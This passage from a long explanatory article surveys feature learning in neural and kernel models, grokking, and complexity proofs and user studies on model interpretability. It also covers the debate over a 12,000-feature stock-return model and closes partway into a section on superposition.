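The training procedure first subtracts the best linear fit from the labels and then takes one large gradient step on the first layer. Weight decay in that step cancels the random starting weights, so only the gradient remains. For a hidden unit with starting weights w₀, the gradient is roughly proportional to Hw₀, where H is the target's average matrix of second derivatives. The target doesn't vary along irrelevant directions, so Hw₀ has no component along them. After that step, only the last layer trains, on a problem with effectively r dimensions instead of d. The learned features also help with other targets that depend on the same directions, which need about r^p further examples, however large d is.

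The proof requires H to have rank r, which rules out some simple targets. For z³ − 3z, the second derivative is 6z, which averages to zero, so the first step does not find the relevant direction. *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit* (Lee, Oko and colleagues, 2024) solves this by reusing examples. After one step on an example, the weights depend on its label, so the next step on that example involves powers of the label. The square of z³ − 3z tends to be large when z is far from zero, so the squared label can be used to find the direction.

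Lee and colleagues prove that, with this reuse, a two-layer network can learn any polynomial of one direction from about d examples, up to logarithmic factors. In their experiment on the cubic target, a network with 1,024 hidden units reached a low test error with roughly d examples when it reused them, but made no real progress even with on the order of d² examples when it saw each one only once.

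Both theorems assume Gaussian inputs and layers trained one after the other, which isn't how people normally train networks. They prove a gap between fixed features and learned ones, not between neural networks and all other models. Lee and colleagues note that a 2020 algorithm by Chen and Meka, which is not a neural network, learns the same polynomials from about d examples.

### Kernel machines that learn features

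Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, a paper that *Science* published in 2024, built a kernel method that learns its features. They call it a recursive feature machine. It uses a Laplace kernel with an adjustable distance,

K_M(x, z) = exp(−γ√((x − z)ᵀM(x − z)))

where M is a d × d matrix and γ sets the width. M starts as the identity matrix, which gives the ordinary Laplace kernel. The algorithm then repeats three steps:

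1. Fit the training labels by kernel regression.
2. At each training input, compute the gradient ∇f(x), which gives the change in the prediction for a small change in each input number.
3. Replace M with the average of ∇f(x)∇f(x)ᵀ over the training inputs, called the average gradient outer product.

Suppose the first fit is f(x) = 3x₁ + 0.1x₂. Its gradient is (3, 0.1) everywhere, so the diagonal entries of M become 9 and 0.01. A difference of 1 in x₁ now counts as a distance of 3, and a difference of 1 in x₂ as a distance of only 0.1, so x₂ has almost no effect on the kernel in the next round.

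The idea came from neural networks. Radhakrishnan and colleagues conjecture that each layer of a trained fully connected network follows a similar rule: WᵀW, where W is the layer's weight matrix, is proportional to the average gradient outer product for that layer's inputs. They prove this only in special cases, but in networks trained on 121 tabular classification tasks, the median correlation between the two matrices was above 0.85. Simon and colleagues call the rule heuristic and inexact, though often strikingly accurate.

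Average accuracy on the 121 tasks was as follows:

| Method | Features | Average accuracy, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Recursive feature machine | Learned | 85.37 |
| Laplace kernel | Fixed | 83.76 |
| Neural tangent kernel | Fixed | 82.70 |
| Random forest | Splits chosen from data | 81.96 |
| Neural network | Learned | 79.37 |

Learning features improved the Laplace kernel by 1.6 points, but the plain Laplace kernel was already 4.4 points ahead of the neural network. These tasks therefore give little reason to think learned features are decisive for tabular data, though they show that a kernel method can learn features and benefit from them.

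The basic machine learns a single reweighting of the raw input, comparable to a network's first layer. Researchers have since added depth. *Average gradient outer product as a mechanism for deep neural collapse* (2024) describes a version that applies the learned matrix, passes the result through an untrained random layer, and repeats. *Iteratively reweighted kernel machines efficiently learn sparse functions* (2025) uses derivatives in a related way to learn certain polynomials in stages, using the simpler terms to identify which variables matter for the more complicated ones. *K-Inverse-RFM* (2026) modifies the algorithm to narrow a remaining gap with networks on mathematical tasks with corrupted data.

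### Grokking outside neural networks

Grokking is an improvement in a model's performance on new data, often sudden, that comes long after the model has fitted its training data. Researchers first reported it in networks learning modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. With a modulus of 61, 50 + 20 = 9.

Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in non-neural models*, trained a recursive feature machine on this task. They encoded each number as a list of 61 digits, all zero except for a single 1, so nothing in the input indicated that 20 comes just before 21. The machine fitted its training examples exactly in every round. For about the first eight rounds, its accuracy on the remaining examples stayed near zero and its test loss hardly changed. Accuracy then rose sharply to 100 per cent.

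The training loss was zero throughout, so it can't explain the jump. Only the matrix M changed between rounds, and it had been changing steadily from the start. Its entries gradually formed stripes, so that the entry linking the numbers a and b came to depend only on their difference or, in some cases, their sum.

Mallinar and colleagues then tested whether the stripes were responsible. They gave an ordinary Gaussian kernel a random matrix with the same striped structure, and it predicted better than the machine that had to learn the stripes. Networks with one hidden layer also developed stripes when they learned the task. Trained on 17.5 per cent of the possible examples, the networks reached perfect test accuracy within several hundred passes through the data if a random striped matrix had first transformed their inputs. Without the transformation, they had not reached it after 3,000. The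 same change to the features helped both kinds of model, which is much better evidence of a shared cause than two similar curves would be.

A theorem also shows that a kernel with suitable striped features carries out the same Fourier-based method that earlier researchers had attributed to networks. The proof applies only when the kernel is given every possible example and a separate matrix for each possible answer, neither of which was true of the machines in the experiments.

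Grokking doesn't always involve learning features. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, produced it in linear regression with two training points, one useful feature and three spurious ones. They started the model with almost no weight on the useful feature and a weight of 0.9 on each of the others. The model did well on the training points early, but weight decay took until about the 2,000th pass to bring its accuracy on new data to a similar level. They also found grokking in Gaussian-process classifiers while an optimiser was tuning the kernel's width and height. Neither kind of model grokked without a penalty on complexity.

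The linear example is contrived, as Miller and colleagues acknowledge, but it shows that late improvement alone is not a sign of learned features. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* describes two quite different cases of grokking in networks, one in which the weights shrank late in training and one in which they grew. In both, the effective parameter counts for training inputs and new inputs moved apart as test error improved, as they do in the second descent of double descent.

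### Traits that remain largely neural

If we train the same network twice from different starting weights, a simple curve often connects the two seemingly unrelated solutions, and the training loss stays close to zero along it. This is called mode connectivity. The networks along the curve make different predictions on new inputs, so they compute different functions.

Linear regression has this property trivially, because if w and w′ both fit the data exactly, so does every weighted average of them. A network's output is not linear in its weights, so nothing guarantees such a path. Wilson considers mode connectivity largely a deep-learning phenomenon, though he cites an exception that Kanoh and Sugiyama found in 2024 in tree ensembles trained by gradient descent.

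*Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* gives a partial explanation for a stricter version, in which two networks share the early part of their training and we can later average their weights without losing accuracy. If the gradients ∇f(x; θ) stop changing at some point, the rest of training is lazy. Averaging the weights then gives the same result as averaging the predictions, which rarely does harm. In a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, averaging began to work around when the gradients became more stable. The explanation is incomplete because some gradients kept changing. After pre-training on another dataset, averaging worked better even though the gradients of one type of parameter changed more.

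In-context learning is the ability of a trained model to pick up a new task from examples in its input, without any change to its weights. Wilson points out that a Gaussian process with a fixed kernel does something similar, since it can use new data to make predictions without altering its features. Transformers can do this across a broader range of tasks. For example, a language model trained only to continue text can forecast numerical time series about as well as models built for that purpose. Wilson informally compares such a transformer to a large collection of Gaussian processes with different kernels, from which it selects a suitable combination for the data. The claim that this breadth is special to networks is based only on the models people have built so far, and nobody has trained a kernel machine or a forest on a comparable amount of text.

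Some of the differences count against networks. When a boosted tree makes a prediction, its weights on the training examples in a leaf lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, even for a very unusual input. A network's tangent kernel has no such limit. On a dataset of houses, *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* found that boosted trees predicted better than a network to begin with, and that their lead grew as the test set contained more inputs far from the centre of the data. The network's kernel values also became more extreme on these inputs. The unbounded kernel may therefore explain the growing gap, but the experiment didn't test this by changing the kernel.

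### What theory could predict by 2026

Simon and colleagues argue that a scientific theory of deep learning is emerging. They say it can already accurately predict the expected test error of lazy networks on a given data set. It also gives a rule for scaling the learning rate with a network's width, so that engineers can tune the rate on a small model and reuse it on a large one.

Theorists have also had success explaining the curvature of the training loss. When a network trains on all its data at once with step size η, the curvature along the steepest direction typically rises to about 2/η (20 for a step size of 0.1) and stays there. On a bowl-shaped loss with curvature c, each step multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηc, so if c is above 2/η, each step overshoots the bottom and lands farther from it than it started. Theorists can now explain why real networks settle near this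 limit instead of diverging, but they can't fully explain why the curvature rises.

The theory of neural networks still has large gaps. Test loss falls as a power of a model's size, data and training compute, but no one can reliably calculate the exponents in advance. Feature learning requires networks that are non-linear in both their inputs and their weights, and there is no general solvable model of such networks. Researchers also don't agree on a formal definition of a feature.

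Simon and colleagues write that the central challenge is "not *opacity*, but *complexity*". The training rule is explicit, and an experimenter can record every weight and gradient, so they are right that nothing is hidden in this sense. But most complaints about uninterpretable networks are that someone who has all these numbers still can't tell what the network computes. The theory they describe mainly predicts aggregates such as the test loss. They say it will be too low-level to settle questions of meaning on its own, and they leave those questions to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to identify the mechanisms inside trained networks.

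### Why learned features matter for interpretability

In a polynomial of degree 1,000, we know before training that the weight numbered 700 will multiply x⁷⁰⁰. There may be too many weights to read, but none of them is a mystery. In a model of the form w·φ(x, v), the weight on a feature means little until someone has worked out what the feature responds to, and that depends on v. Learned features therefore add a step to interpretation that extra parameters alone do not. (Fixed features aren't always meaningful either. Those of a lazy network are gradients at random weights.)

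The extra step is necessary for any model that learns features, neural or not. When Mallinar and colleagues trained recursive feature machines on multiplication instead of addition, the matrix M had no obvious pattern. The stripes appeared only after they reordered the numbers as powers of 2. With a modulus of 61, for example, 8 is 2³, 16 is 2⁴, and their product is 2⁷, or 6, so multiplying the numbers becomes adding their exponents. Someone who had all 14,884 entries of the matrix but didn't think to reorder them would probably have missed the structure. This was also a favourable case, because a single matrix acts directly on the input, whereas a deep network builds features out of other features over many layers.

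Knowing how models learn features can also help people inspect them. Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained a network to detect lipstick in photographs of faces with 90.79 per cent accuracy. The average gradient outer product indicated that the network was relying on the eyes. To check, they replaced the lips in every test photograph with those of one person, which reduced accuracy by 3.66 percentage points, whereas replacing the eyes instead reduced it by 27.22 points.

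## Proofs and user studies on how hard each model class is to explain

Learned features are one reason to expect neural networks to be harder to explain than other models. Researchers have also compared model classes directly, by proving how much computation certain explanations require and by testing how well people understand the models they are shown.

### Three questions about a single decision

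Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, set out to test the common belief that linear models and decision trees are more interpretable than deep networks. Their models take yes-or-no inputs and return a yes-or-no decision. Suppose a lender approves a loan when

5a + 3b + 2c + d ≥ 6

where each letter is 1 if the applicant meets a certain condition and 0 if not. An applicant who meets only a and b scores 8 and gets the loan. Barceló and colleagues ask three questions about such a decision:

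1. What is the smallest number of inputs that would have to change to flip it? Here the answer is one, because without a the score drops to 3.
2. What is the smallest set of inputs that guarantees the decision, whatever the others are? Here it is a and b together. On its own, a guarantees only 5 points and b only 3.
3. If we fix some of the inputs, how many settings of the rest lead to approval? With a = 1, seven of the eight settings of b, c and d do.

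For a given question, they call one model class more interpretable than another if answering the question for that class takes less computation in the worst case. The table also includes a simpler version of the second question, which asks whether a given set of inputs is enough to guarantee the decision. The last column comes from *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025), which covers the same questions for ensembles that decide by vote.

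| Question | Linear classifier | Decision tree | Multilayer network | Tree ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that flips the decision | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Smallest set that guarantees it | Polynomial | NP-complete | Σ₂-complete | Σ₂-complete |
| Does a given set guarantee it? | Polynomial | Polynomial | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Number of settings that lead to approval | #P-complete | Polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

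"Polynomial" means that computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size, such as its square. For an NP-complete problem, a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, but nobody knows a polynomial method for finding one, and most computer scientists believe none exists. For a coNP-complete problem, a computer can quickly check a proposed counterexample. Σ₂-complete problems are harder still, because even checking a proposed solution can require solving a coNP-complete problem. #P-complete problems require counting the solutions, and researchers believe these are the hardest problems in the table.

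The proofs broadly support the common belief that neural networks are harder to explain, since they are never easier than linear classifiers or single trees and are usually harder. The proofs don't rank linear classifiers against trees, because linear classifiers are easier to explain when we want the smallest set of inputs that guarantees a decision, while trees are easier for counting problems.

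In a linear classifier, each input contributes a known amount to the score, so we can find the smallest set of inputs that guarantees the decision by sorting the contributions and taking the largest first. A tree has no such ordering. The inputs tested on the path to a leaf always guarantee the decision, but some may be unnecessary. For example, a tree might test a, then test b on both branches and return the value of b. The path contains both inputs, although b alone determines the decision. Finding the shortest explanation in a large tree can require searching a vast number of subsets.

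Counting is easy for a tree because its leaves don't overlap. With 50 inputs, a leaf reached after three questions covers 2⁴⁷ settings, and we only have to add up the settings covered by the leaves labelled "approve". For a linear classifier, we have to count the combinations of weights that reach the threshold, and no such shortcut is known when the weights can be arbitrarily large. But if the 50 weights are whole numbers from 0 to 100, the total is at most 5,000, and a computer can keep a running tally of how many combinations give each total. Barceló and colleagues prove that small whole-number weights allow counting in polynomial time for linear classifiers but not for networks. They also prove that a computer can efficiently approximate the count for a linear classifier but, under standard assumptions, not for networks in general.

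Neural networks are hard to explain because they can compute any logical formula. A ReLU unit that computes max(0, 1 − x) acts as NOT, and one that computes max(0, x₁ + … + xₙ − (n − 1)) acts as AND. So any hard question about formulas is also a hard question about some network, though that network may be nothing like the ones people train.

Depth makes a difference only in a finer-grained analysis. Barceló and colleagues treat the number of changes permitted in the first question as a small fixed quantity and limit the precision of the weights. They then prove, under a further assumption that specialists generally accept, that the question is strictly easier for networks with 6 layers than for networks with 36.

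### Explaining one decision or the whole model

An auditor may care more about which inputs the lender's model ever uses than about a single applicant. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, study this kind of question by looking for the smallest set of inputs that settles the decision for every applicant. They prove that this set is unique and contains exactly the inputs that can change the decision for at least one applicant. For a single decision, by contrast, the number of equally short explanations can grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

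Finding this set takes polynomial time for a tree, because we can compare its leaves in pairs. For a linear classifier, it is coNP-complete. Suppose the lender changes the rule to

6a + 4b + 2c + d ≥ 6

The first three terms always add up to an even number. If they come to 4 or less, one more point isn't enough, and if they come to 6 or more, the applicant gets the loan without it. The input d therefore never affects a decision, even though its weight isn't zero. With many large weights, it can be very hard to tell whether any combination of the other inputs gives a total that d could push over the threshold.

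The problem is also coNP-complete for multilayer networks, so by this measure it is no easier for linear classifiers. For networks, it is easier than finding the smallest set of inputs for a single decision. A program that verifies properties of networks can solve it by testing the inputs one at a time, but may have to test exponentially many sets for a single decision.

This result makes linear classifiers look worse than they are in practice. An auditor who finds a non-zero weight on a forbidden input will probably object without first proving that the weight could change a decision.

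### Why tree ensembles are as hard as networks

In the table, tree ensembles are in the same complexity class as multilayer networks on all four questions. Bassan and colleagues asked whether the difficulty comes from the size of the trees or from their number.

These questions stay hard even when every tree has a small fixed size, but fixing the number of trees makes all but one of the questions solvable in polynomial time. Each input ends up in one leaf of each tree, so a program can go through every combination of leaves. Three trees with 100 leaves each have a million combinations, which a computer can check easily, but a hundred trees with eight leaves each have about 2 × 10⁹⁰. The question that stays hard is finding the smallest set of features that guarantees a decision, which is already NP-complete for a single tree.

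Bassan and colleagues therefore suggest using a few deep trees instead of many shallow ones when interpretability matters. This is good advice for someone writing explanation software, but someone following the model by hand might well prefer the shallow trees.

Linear classifiers become hard to explain in even smaller groups. With only two, finding the smallest change that flips their joint decision is already NP-complete. One classifier can test whether a weighted total is too small and the other whether it is too large, so together they can test whether it equals an exact number. Finding a combination of inputs that hits an exact number is a well-known hard problem. But combining neural networks doesn't move them into a harder complexity class, because we can merge several networks into a single larger one.

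A fully grown tree that fits every noisy label is still a single tree, so three of the four questions can still be answered in polynomial time. Fitting noise exactly doesn't put a model in a harder class. The questions become harder when many trees vote, and voting also limits the effect of wrong labels on a forest's predictions.

Shapley values divide a prediction among the inputs by averaging each input's effect over all possible orders of revealing the inputs. Bassan and colleagues prove that computing these values for tree ensembles is #P-hard, even when the inputs are independent. This seems to contradict everyday practice. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that a standard algorithm, Tree-SHAP, calculates them exactly and efficiently for random forests and XGBoost.

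The two claims are compatible if they concern different outputs. The Shapley values of a sum are the sums of the Shapley values of its parts, so when an ensemble's output is a total score, an algorithm can compute each tree's values separately and add them. The hardness result is about the yes-or-no decision that follows from the votes, and this method doesn't work there because the decision is not a sum of the trees' outputs.

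### What worst-case complexity leaves out

The proofs describe how computing time grows with model size for the hardest model of each size. A trained network could be much easier to analyse than one designed to encode a difficult formula. Many NP-complete problems are manageable in practice, and Bassan and colleagues cite researchers who translate tree ensembles into logical formulas and explain them with general-purpose solvers. With only 20 yes-or-no inputs, a computer can try all 1,048,576 settings on a model of any class.

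People may still be unable to read a model that a computer can query in polynomial time. Nobody could understand the whole of a decision tree with a million leaves, for example, though a computer can query it easily. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge that most definitions of interpretability refer to people, and they don't claim that theirs is the right one.

The four questions are also only about inputs and outputs, so answering all of them would tell us little about the features a network has learned. For example, we could know that 2,000 particular pixels guarantee that a network calls a photograph a cat without knowing what the network detected in them.

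Finally, the theorems don't involve training data. Explaining a linear classifier with 1,000 weights is in the same complexity class whether it learned them from 100 examples or from 100,000. The results therefore don't depend on overparameterisation, double descent or benign overfitting.

### Showing and hiding the weights of a linear model

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018, final version 2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested whether people do better with a model they can see into. They ran four experiments in which 3,800 people recruited online estimated New York apartment prices with help from a linear regression. The model used either two features or eight, and participants either saw its weights or saw it as a black box. They chose the apartments so that the two models' rounded predictions nearly always matched and only the presentation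 differed.

The two-feature model was

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

In the first experiment, 1,250 participants guessed what the model would predict. Those who could see the two-feature formula guessed most accurately. The reported test statistic implies that their average error was about 0.9 standard deviations lower than that of the other groups. Those who saw all eight weights were the least accurate, by about 0.6 standard deviations, so showing the weights helped only when there were few of them. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to the American average, gave the same pattern.

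Better understanding didn't lead to better use of the model. The model was more accurate than the participants for ordinary apartments, so they would have done best to copy its predictions. But those who saw the simple formula followed the model's predictions no more closely than those who saw the eight-feature black box.

The experimenters also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the formula values at $1,516,000 because it adds $350,000 for every bathroom. In both the first and second experiments, people who saw the weights corrected this overestimate less than people who didn't. For a less unusual apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, seeing the weights made no significant difference to how far people departed from the model.

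This harmful effect seems to depend on how people use the model. It did not appear in the third experiment, in which 1,000 people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model. It returned in the fourth, with 800 people, but was not significant among those warned that the apartment was unusual. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra numbers distracted people from the odd combination of rooms. Pointing out unusual cases may therefore help more than hiding the weights.

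The visible weights helped one group, the experimenters. They saw from the formula that it put too much value on bathrooms, and used this to design the three-bathroom apartment. They point out that such a weakness would have been harder to find in a black box. Someone checking a model before anyone uses it may need the weights more than someone making a quick estimate.

The experiments tested ways of presenting a linear regression to lay people. They didn't compare model classes, because the black box was the same kind of model with its weights hidden.

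### Random forests against trees and linear formulas

Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) compared model classes in *It's Just Not That Simple*. The models in their first study predicted which Portuguese pupils would fail their final year, and those in their second predicted which houses near Seattle would sell for at least $645,000. They recruited 168 people who worked in education for the first study and 168 who worked in real estate for the second. Each person saw one supposedly interpretable model (a decision tree or a linear regression) and one black box (a random forest, with or without Shapley-value explanations).

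The participants had to predict a model's output for one case and name its most important feature. Neither study found a significant difference between the interpretable models and the black boxes on either task. In the education study, people named the right feature in 137 of 160 cases with an interpretable model and in 147 of 160 with a black box. They also found the interpretable models more confusing.

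People had particular trouble with the tree diagram. In the housing study, the 76 people who saw it mostly split among three features, which got 30, 24 and 20 votes. Of the 84 people who saw the linear formula, 71 chose the same feature. Bell and colleagues found that many people chose the feature at the top of the tree or at the end of a branch, although the instructions had told them which features mattered most.

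Those instructions are also a reason to be careful with the result. Everyone, including the people with the black box, received a summary of how important each feature was to the model as a whole. They could name the most important one by reading the display, without understanding how the forest worked internally. The study is good evidence that a short summary can be easier to use than a full tree diagram, but weak evidence that a person could work out what a forest of many trees computes.

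Bell and colleagues similarly write that people can understand what a model does without knowing how it works, as they do with a television. Their study included no neural networks, and each participant did each task only once per model, so the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that the model classes are equally easy to understand.

### Rudin's case for simple models

In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin calls the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth. If simple models predict as well as complex ones, nobody needs to explain a black box. Her best-known example is a list of three if-then rules, based on age, sex and earlier offences, that predicts rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts have used.

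Rudin also distrusts explanations added to a black box afterwards. If a simple explanation matched the black box on every input, we could use it in place of the black box. If it doesn't match, it is wrong about some decisions, and the person affected may not know which.

The results from Bell and colleagues give some support to the claim about accuracy. On the pupil data, logistic regression, a linear method, was right 88 per cent of the time, and XGBoost, the best black box, was right 89 per cent of the time. The figures for the housing data were the same. These figures make all the models look better than they are, though, because always giving the more common answer would be right about 75 per cent of the time on either dataset.

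A tax office that can inspect only a quarter of the houses cares more about the top of the list. In the top quarter, 85 per cent of XGBoost's picks were expensive, compared with 78 per cent for the best interpretable model. The real lead may be smaller. About a quarter of all the houses were expensive, so the share of a model's picks that are expensive should nearly equal the share of all expensive houses that it finds. But XGBoost found only 77 per cent of the expensive houses, three points more than the best interpretable model.

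Additive models are another option for tables of data. They have the form

y = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

where each f is a smooth curve. Anyone can plot the curve for age, say, and read off how the prediction changes with it. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* reports that these models compete with neural networks on tabular data, especially when the data sets are small, and that boosted trees generally do better than deep networks.

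Only the result about additive models directly supports Rudin's argument. Boosted trees show that neural networks are often unnecessary for tabular data, but a large boosted ensemble isn't simple, and the complexity proofs show that it can be just as hard to explain as a neural network.

Some models also count as interpretable for reasons largely unrelated to size. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a benchmark of interpretable models, limits the depth of its decision trees so that a person can follow them. But it also includes nearest-neighbour methods, because the most similar stored examples fully determine each prediction. A model can therefore fit the noise in its training data exactly, as the nearest-neighbour rule does, and still count as interpretable.

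### Rashomon sets

Rudin uses the idea of a Rashomon set to explain why simple models do so well. This is the set of all models whose error is within a small margin of the best model's. If the set is large, Rudin argues, it probably contains at least one model that people can understand.

A rough calculation shows why this is plausible. Suppose one model in a thousand is accurate enough, and 10,000 models are simple. If the simple models were like random draws from all the models, the chance that none was accurate enough would be 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 22,000.

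Small, noisy data sets tend to have large Rashomon sets. With 1,044 pupils, an accuracy of 88 per cent has a standard error of about one percentage point, so it is hard to tell logistic regression and XGBoost apart on accuracy. If much of the remaining error comes from chance events in the pupils' lives, no model could do much better.

The weak point is the assumption that simple models resemble random draws. In a table about pupils, somebody has already chosen inputs that matter, such as earlier grades, so a short rule has a fair chance of being accurate. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 numbers, and no single one is much help in telling whether it shows a cat. A decision tree with 100 leaves can use at most 99 of those numbers. Even a Gaussian process, which isn't simple in Rudin's sense, was far less accurate on these photographs than Zhang's Inception network.

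The Rashomon set for photographs may still be enormous. Training the same network from different starting weights gives different models with similar accuracy, with no obvious limit to how many one could produce. But they are all large networks, so the size of the set doesn't guarantee that it contains a small tree or a short formula.

Language raises the same difficulty, because the effect of a word depends on the words around it. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* likewise describes very large data sets with poorly defined features as the case where decision trees do not outperform networks.

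For images, Rudin's answer is to build interpretable parts into the network. With Chaofan Chen and others, she developed networks that classify a bird by comparing parts of its photograph, such as the head or wing, with similar-looking parts of training photographs. A person can judge whether the matches make sense. But the network still measures similarity using features learned over many layers, so the person can see which parts it matched but not why they scored as similar.

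## What researchers find when they inspect trained models

Experts also gather evidence by taking apart one trained model to find out what it does. The complexity proofs, by contrast, are about the hardest model of each size, and the user studies tested lay people on small models. In a recent dispute in finance, a model's inventors and critics still disagree about what it had learned, even though it is a linear regression on fixed features, which statisticians understand about as well as any model.

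### Forecasting the stock market with 12,000 features

Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2024), in *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction*, argue that models with more parameters than observations predict stock returns better than simple ones. They tested this on monthly US stock market returns from 1926 to 2020, using 15 inputs for each month, such as the dividend-price ratio, inflation and the latest market return. They expanded these into as many as 12,000 random Fourier features, each the sine or cosine of a random weighted sum of the inputs. They then fitted a linear regression to only the previous 12 months, so the largest model had 1,000 parameters per training example. They used the forecast to set how much to bet on the market the following month, then moved the 12-month window forward and refitted the model.

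Kelly's lecture slides *The Virtue of Complexity* (2025) report that the volatility of the strategy's returns spiked at around 12 features, the interpolation threshold, and then fell, while its average return kept rising. The largest models had an annual Sharpe ratio of about 0.4 (average return above the safe interest rate, divided by volatility). The part of the return not explained by holding the market had a t-statistic of 2.9, well above the usual cut-off of about 2. Kelly's explanation is that a larger model can approximate the unknown true relationship more closely, while choosing the smallest coefficients keeps the variance down. He recommends using "the largest P you can compute", where P is the number of features.

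The strategy also tended to sell shares before recessions, which Malamud and colleagues took as a sign that it had learned to do so.

### Twelve weights instead of 12,000

Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, rewrote the forecast as a weighted sum of the training labels, which is possible for any kernel method. The labels are the last 12 monthly returns, so 12 weights fully describe how the model turns past returns into a forecast.

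With this many random features, the model behaves almost like a Gaussian kernel. The similarity between two months whose inputs are a distance D apart is about e^(−2D²), which is 0.61 at a distance of 0.5, 0.14 at a distance of 1 and 0.0003 at a distance of 2. Most of the inputs change slowly, so the most recent month is usually the most similar to the present one and gets the largest weight. This makes the model act like a momentum strategy, which bets on the market because it has just gone up. When the inputs are volatile, even recent months differ from the present, and all the weights shrink. The strategy therefore bets less in turbulent periods, which explains its sales before recessions without assuming any foresight.

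The match with a plain Gaussian kernel isn't exact, because Malamud and colleagues also rescaled the features within each 12-month window. Nagel found by experiment that a small adjustment to the kernel corrects for this. The adjusted kernel's weights on the latest return had a correlation of 0.99 with those of the 12,000-feature model.

Nagel also wrote down a much simpler rule. It averages the last 12 returns with weights proportional to 12, 11, 10, down to 1, then divides by the average variance of the 15 inputs over the same months. After Nagel accounted for this rule, the return unexplained by the market fell by about two thirds and was no longer statistically significant.

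The model might still have learned from the data that momentum was profitable, so Nagel ran two tests. In the first, he added to the returns an artificial component that tended to reverse within two months, so that momentum lost money. In the second, he kept the real returns but randomly flipped the direction of each unexpected change in the inputs. This removes much of the inputs' information about returns without altering how slowly they change or how volatile they are at any given time. The table gives each strategy's information ratio, which is the average return not explained by the market, divided by that return's volatility.

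| Data | 12,000 features | Adjusted Gaussian kernel | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.255 | 0.306 | 0.388 |
| Returns that reverse | −0.193 | −0.185 | −0.432 |
| Inputs with flipped changes | 0.228 | 0.278 | 0.388 |

The large model kept following momentum when momentum lost money, and it did almost as well with the scrambled inputs as with the real ones. Both results are strong evidence that it had not learned a pattern from the returns. The second test is a little less conclusive, because Nagel's method preserves the volatility of the inputs, which might itself help to predict returns.

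With a window of only 12 months, the method can do little but average the recent past. If it had decades of data, it could find distant months that resembled the present and average the returns that followed them. Its weights don't depend on the labels, but this alone doesn't show that it fails to learn, because the same is true of kernel methods that do learn.

### The reply and a third reading

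Kelly and Malamud (2025), in *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity*, reply that the criticisms have little bearing on their theory or empirical findings. They distinguish "nominal" complexity, the raw parameter count, from "effective" complexity. They also ran a placebo test in which they replaced the inputs with artificial ones that changed just as slowly, and the strategy stopped working. Nagel answers that the artificial inputs had constant volatility, so the model could no longer reduce its bets in turbulent periods. His own scrambled inputs kept the changes in volatility, and the strategy still worked. His answer is convincing because it explains both results.

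They also object that Nagel constructed his simple rule after seeing how the large model behaved. That matters less when he is using the rule to describe what the model does than it would if he were recommending it to investors.

Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction*, propose an even simpler description. The original regression had no intercept, the constant term that normally represents the average return, so the features had to stand in for it. When they added an intercept, the returns from trading on the 12,000-feature model had a correlation of 0.86 with those from trading on the average return over the last 12 months. The unexplained return had a t-statistic of 3.18, which fell to 1.46 once they accounted for the 12-month-average strategy. From 1975 to 2020, the model's Sharpe ratio was 0.34, compared with 0.56 for holding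 the market.

They also used cross-validation to choose the ridge penalty each month. The result was often the largest penalty available, which reduces the model to the historical average. In a typical month, the model with 12,000 features had about 2.5 effective parameters.

Their account fits the corrected model better than the original. Without an intercept, the correlation with the strategy based on the historical average is only 0.38, so Nagel's volatility-adjusted momentum seems the better description of what Malamud and colleagues built.

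Guo and colleagues also found the familiar peak in test error, but linear theory explains why this peak is not evidence of a signal. If the inputs have no relation to returns, the equal-variance formula for linear regression reduces to its variance term, which falls from infinity at the threshold to about a thousandth of the noise variance at 1,000 features per training example. Test error therefore falls again even when there is nothing to learn, because the forecasts shrink towards a constant.

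Large models may still be useful in finance. In his slides, Kelly reports similar gains for bonds, currencies and other assets, and Nagel accepts that large models may have advantages when there is enough data. Chen, Kelly and Malamud (2025) argue that standard machine-learning methods can substantially understate how predictable returns are. That claim is about the market and doesn't change what this particular model was doing.

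Experts can misread a model even when they have exact formulas for its test error. Nagel could correct the mistake with algebra because the features were fixed and there were only 12 training examples. No one can write down a comparably short description in advance for a network that learns its features.

### More features than neurons

Many neurons in trained networks respond to several unrelated things, so researchers can't simply read a network neuron by neuron, with one neuron for cats and another for wheels. A leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, demonstrated superposition in small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022).

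Suppose a layer has two neurons but the data contain five features worth representing. The layer can assign each feature a direction in the plane, with neighbouring directions 72 degrees apart. When only the first feature is active, at strength 1, measuring the layer's activity along the five directions gives 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. Subtracting 0.31 from each and replacing negative numbers with zero leaves only the first feature, at 0.69, which the next layer can scale to 1. The method fails when several features are active at once, so it works best for features that are rarely active.

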